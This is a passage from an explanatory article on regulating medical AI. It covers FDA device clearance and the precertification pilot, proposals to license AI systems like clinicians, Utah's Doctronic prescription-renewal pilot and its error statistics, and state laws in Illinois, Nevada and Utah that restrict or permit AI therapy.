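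So far, FDA seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the agency cleared an UpDoc product in which a language model conducts the conversation while a fixed protocol operates underneath and a clinician supervises. This seems to conflict with MedTech Dive's report that no device on the market was using generative AI in a regulated way. The two sources may disagree about whether a model that only handles the conversation counts as a regulated use, or the product may not have reached the market yet. Either way, the clearance covered a narrow function and doesn't establish how FDA would treat a product that answers any question.

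### Approving companies instead of products

FDA has already tried assessing companies. From 2017 to 2022, it ran a pilot called the Software Precertification Program with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Samsung. FDA proposed to examine how well a company designs, tests and monitors its software. A company that did this well would be able to release lower-risk products with little or no individual review, and would report on how the products performed.

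Assessing companies suits software that changes often. A company with a good process would notice that a new model refuses fewer clinical questions, and FDA wouldn't have to review every update. This approach could also address flaws that many products share. One assessment of OpenAI, for example, might help protect users of every health product built on its models. The premise this approach would strengthen most is that someone catches errors in time.

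A good company can still make a bad product, though, and a reviewer who has approved the company may look less closely at what it sells. The approach also favors large companies that can document their processes. In its September 2022 final report on the pilot, FDA concluded that the approach wasn't practical under its current legal authority and that Congress would have to change the law. Congress has not created such a program.

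Regulators would also have to decide which company to approve. The developer of a model knows how it was trained, while the company that turns it into an appointment assistant chooses its instructions, its filters and the records it can access. Approving only one of them would leave part of the product unexamined.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

A more ambitious proposal is to license AI systems. FDA cited two articles proposing versions of this, one by Patel and Blumenthal and the other by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. According to the agency's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, the argument is that generative AI is "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules. The proposed alternative borrows from medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic reevaluation and public reporting.

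A licensed system would have a scope of practice, as a nurse or pharmacist does. It might begin by answering questions about minor illnesses under a doctor's supervision, then work independently if its record was good. Licensing would still limit the system to certain tasks, but regulators would choose them using evidence about that system. This would improve on sorting tasks in advance because regulators could expand or reduce the scope as they learned how much harm the system did.

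The comparison with doctors is limited because a person who passes a difficult medical exam can usually also handle easier problems and talk to a patient, but the same can't be assumed of a model. The Oxford-led trial found that a model's medical knowledge may not reach the people using it, so an exam for models would have to include ordinary users, which would make it slower and more expensive.

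Licenses also work partly because a doctor can lose one. Suspending a careless doctor affects only that doctor's patients, but suspending a model used by thousands of clinics would take it away from all of them on the same day, so a regulator may hesitate. The regulator would also have to decide whether an updated model needs a new license. In the United States, the states license clinicians while FDA regulates devices, so a state license alone wouldn't exempt a model from federal device law.

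### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing something close to supervised practice. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that agrees to conditions and provides data.

The system asks the patient questions, checks the existing prescription and either renews it or refers the patient to a doctor. It started with about 190 common drugs. The state excluded several kinds of drugs, such as those for pain and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), because of the risk of misuse or harm. Under the announced terms, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the system could renew prescriptions in that class on its own.

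A prescription renewal still requires someone to notice if the patient has become pregnant, developed kidney disease or started taking a drug that interacts with the prescribed one. This makes it less administrative than it looks, even though a doctor has already chosen the drug. On FDA's axes, the system would be close to fully autonomous, and its consequences would depend heavily on the drug.

The 250 reviews protect well against common mistakes but less well against rare ones. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, the next 10,000 renewals in the class would include about 120 serious errors. The actual rate could be far lower, and continued checks could detect a problem, but 250 clean cases can't establish that the system is safe on its own.

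The benefit could also be large. Many people stop taking drugs they need because they can't get a renewal in time, and a patient who misses weeks of blood pressure medication is at risk too. A fair evaluation would compare the system's errors with the harm from missed doses and with the errors doctors make when they approve renewals quickly. Unlike most of the other proposals, the pilot can produce this evidence, but it exposes patients to the system while the state is still finding out whether it works. Utah also can't waive federal law, so the system may still need FDA review as a medical device.

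### State laws on AI therapy

Other states have restricted AI's role instead. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals can't let AI make therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients, but they can use it for scheduling, billing and, with some conditions, notes. Violations can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

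That same year, Nevada passed a law prohibiting companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental or behavioral health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI, and it restricts how companies use people's data and advertise to them in these conversations.

The Illinois law also sorts software by task. Legislators judged therapy to be high-stakes and paperwork low-stakes, so they banned AI from the first and allowed it for the second. This makes the sorting clearer for one kind of care, and a company can't escape the ban by showing that its chatbot is good at therapy. But the law still relies on the product and its users keeping to the permitted tasks. A chatbot sold as a companion or for general self-help may fall outside the law even if a depressed user talks to it every night.

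A ban also harms patients if the banned product would have helped them. Therabot helped people in its trial, and many people with depression can't get a therapist. If a law keeps a monitored product built for treatment off the market, some of those people will probably use a general-purpose chatbot instead. Utah's approach avoids that problem, but telling users that they are talking to AI does little to make its answers safer.

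How long these laws will last is uncertain. According to the Petrie-Flom Center, 48 states together have more than 200 AI statutes, mostly narrow rules on topics such as transparency, consumer protection and child safety. An executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, lets the Justice Department go to court against state rules on AI that it considers too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the Illinois ban stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it, or the state changes it.
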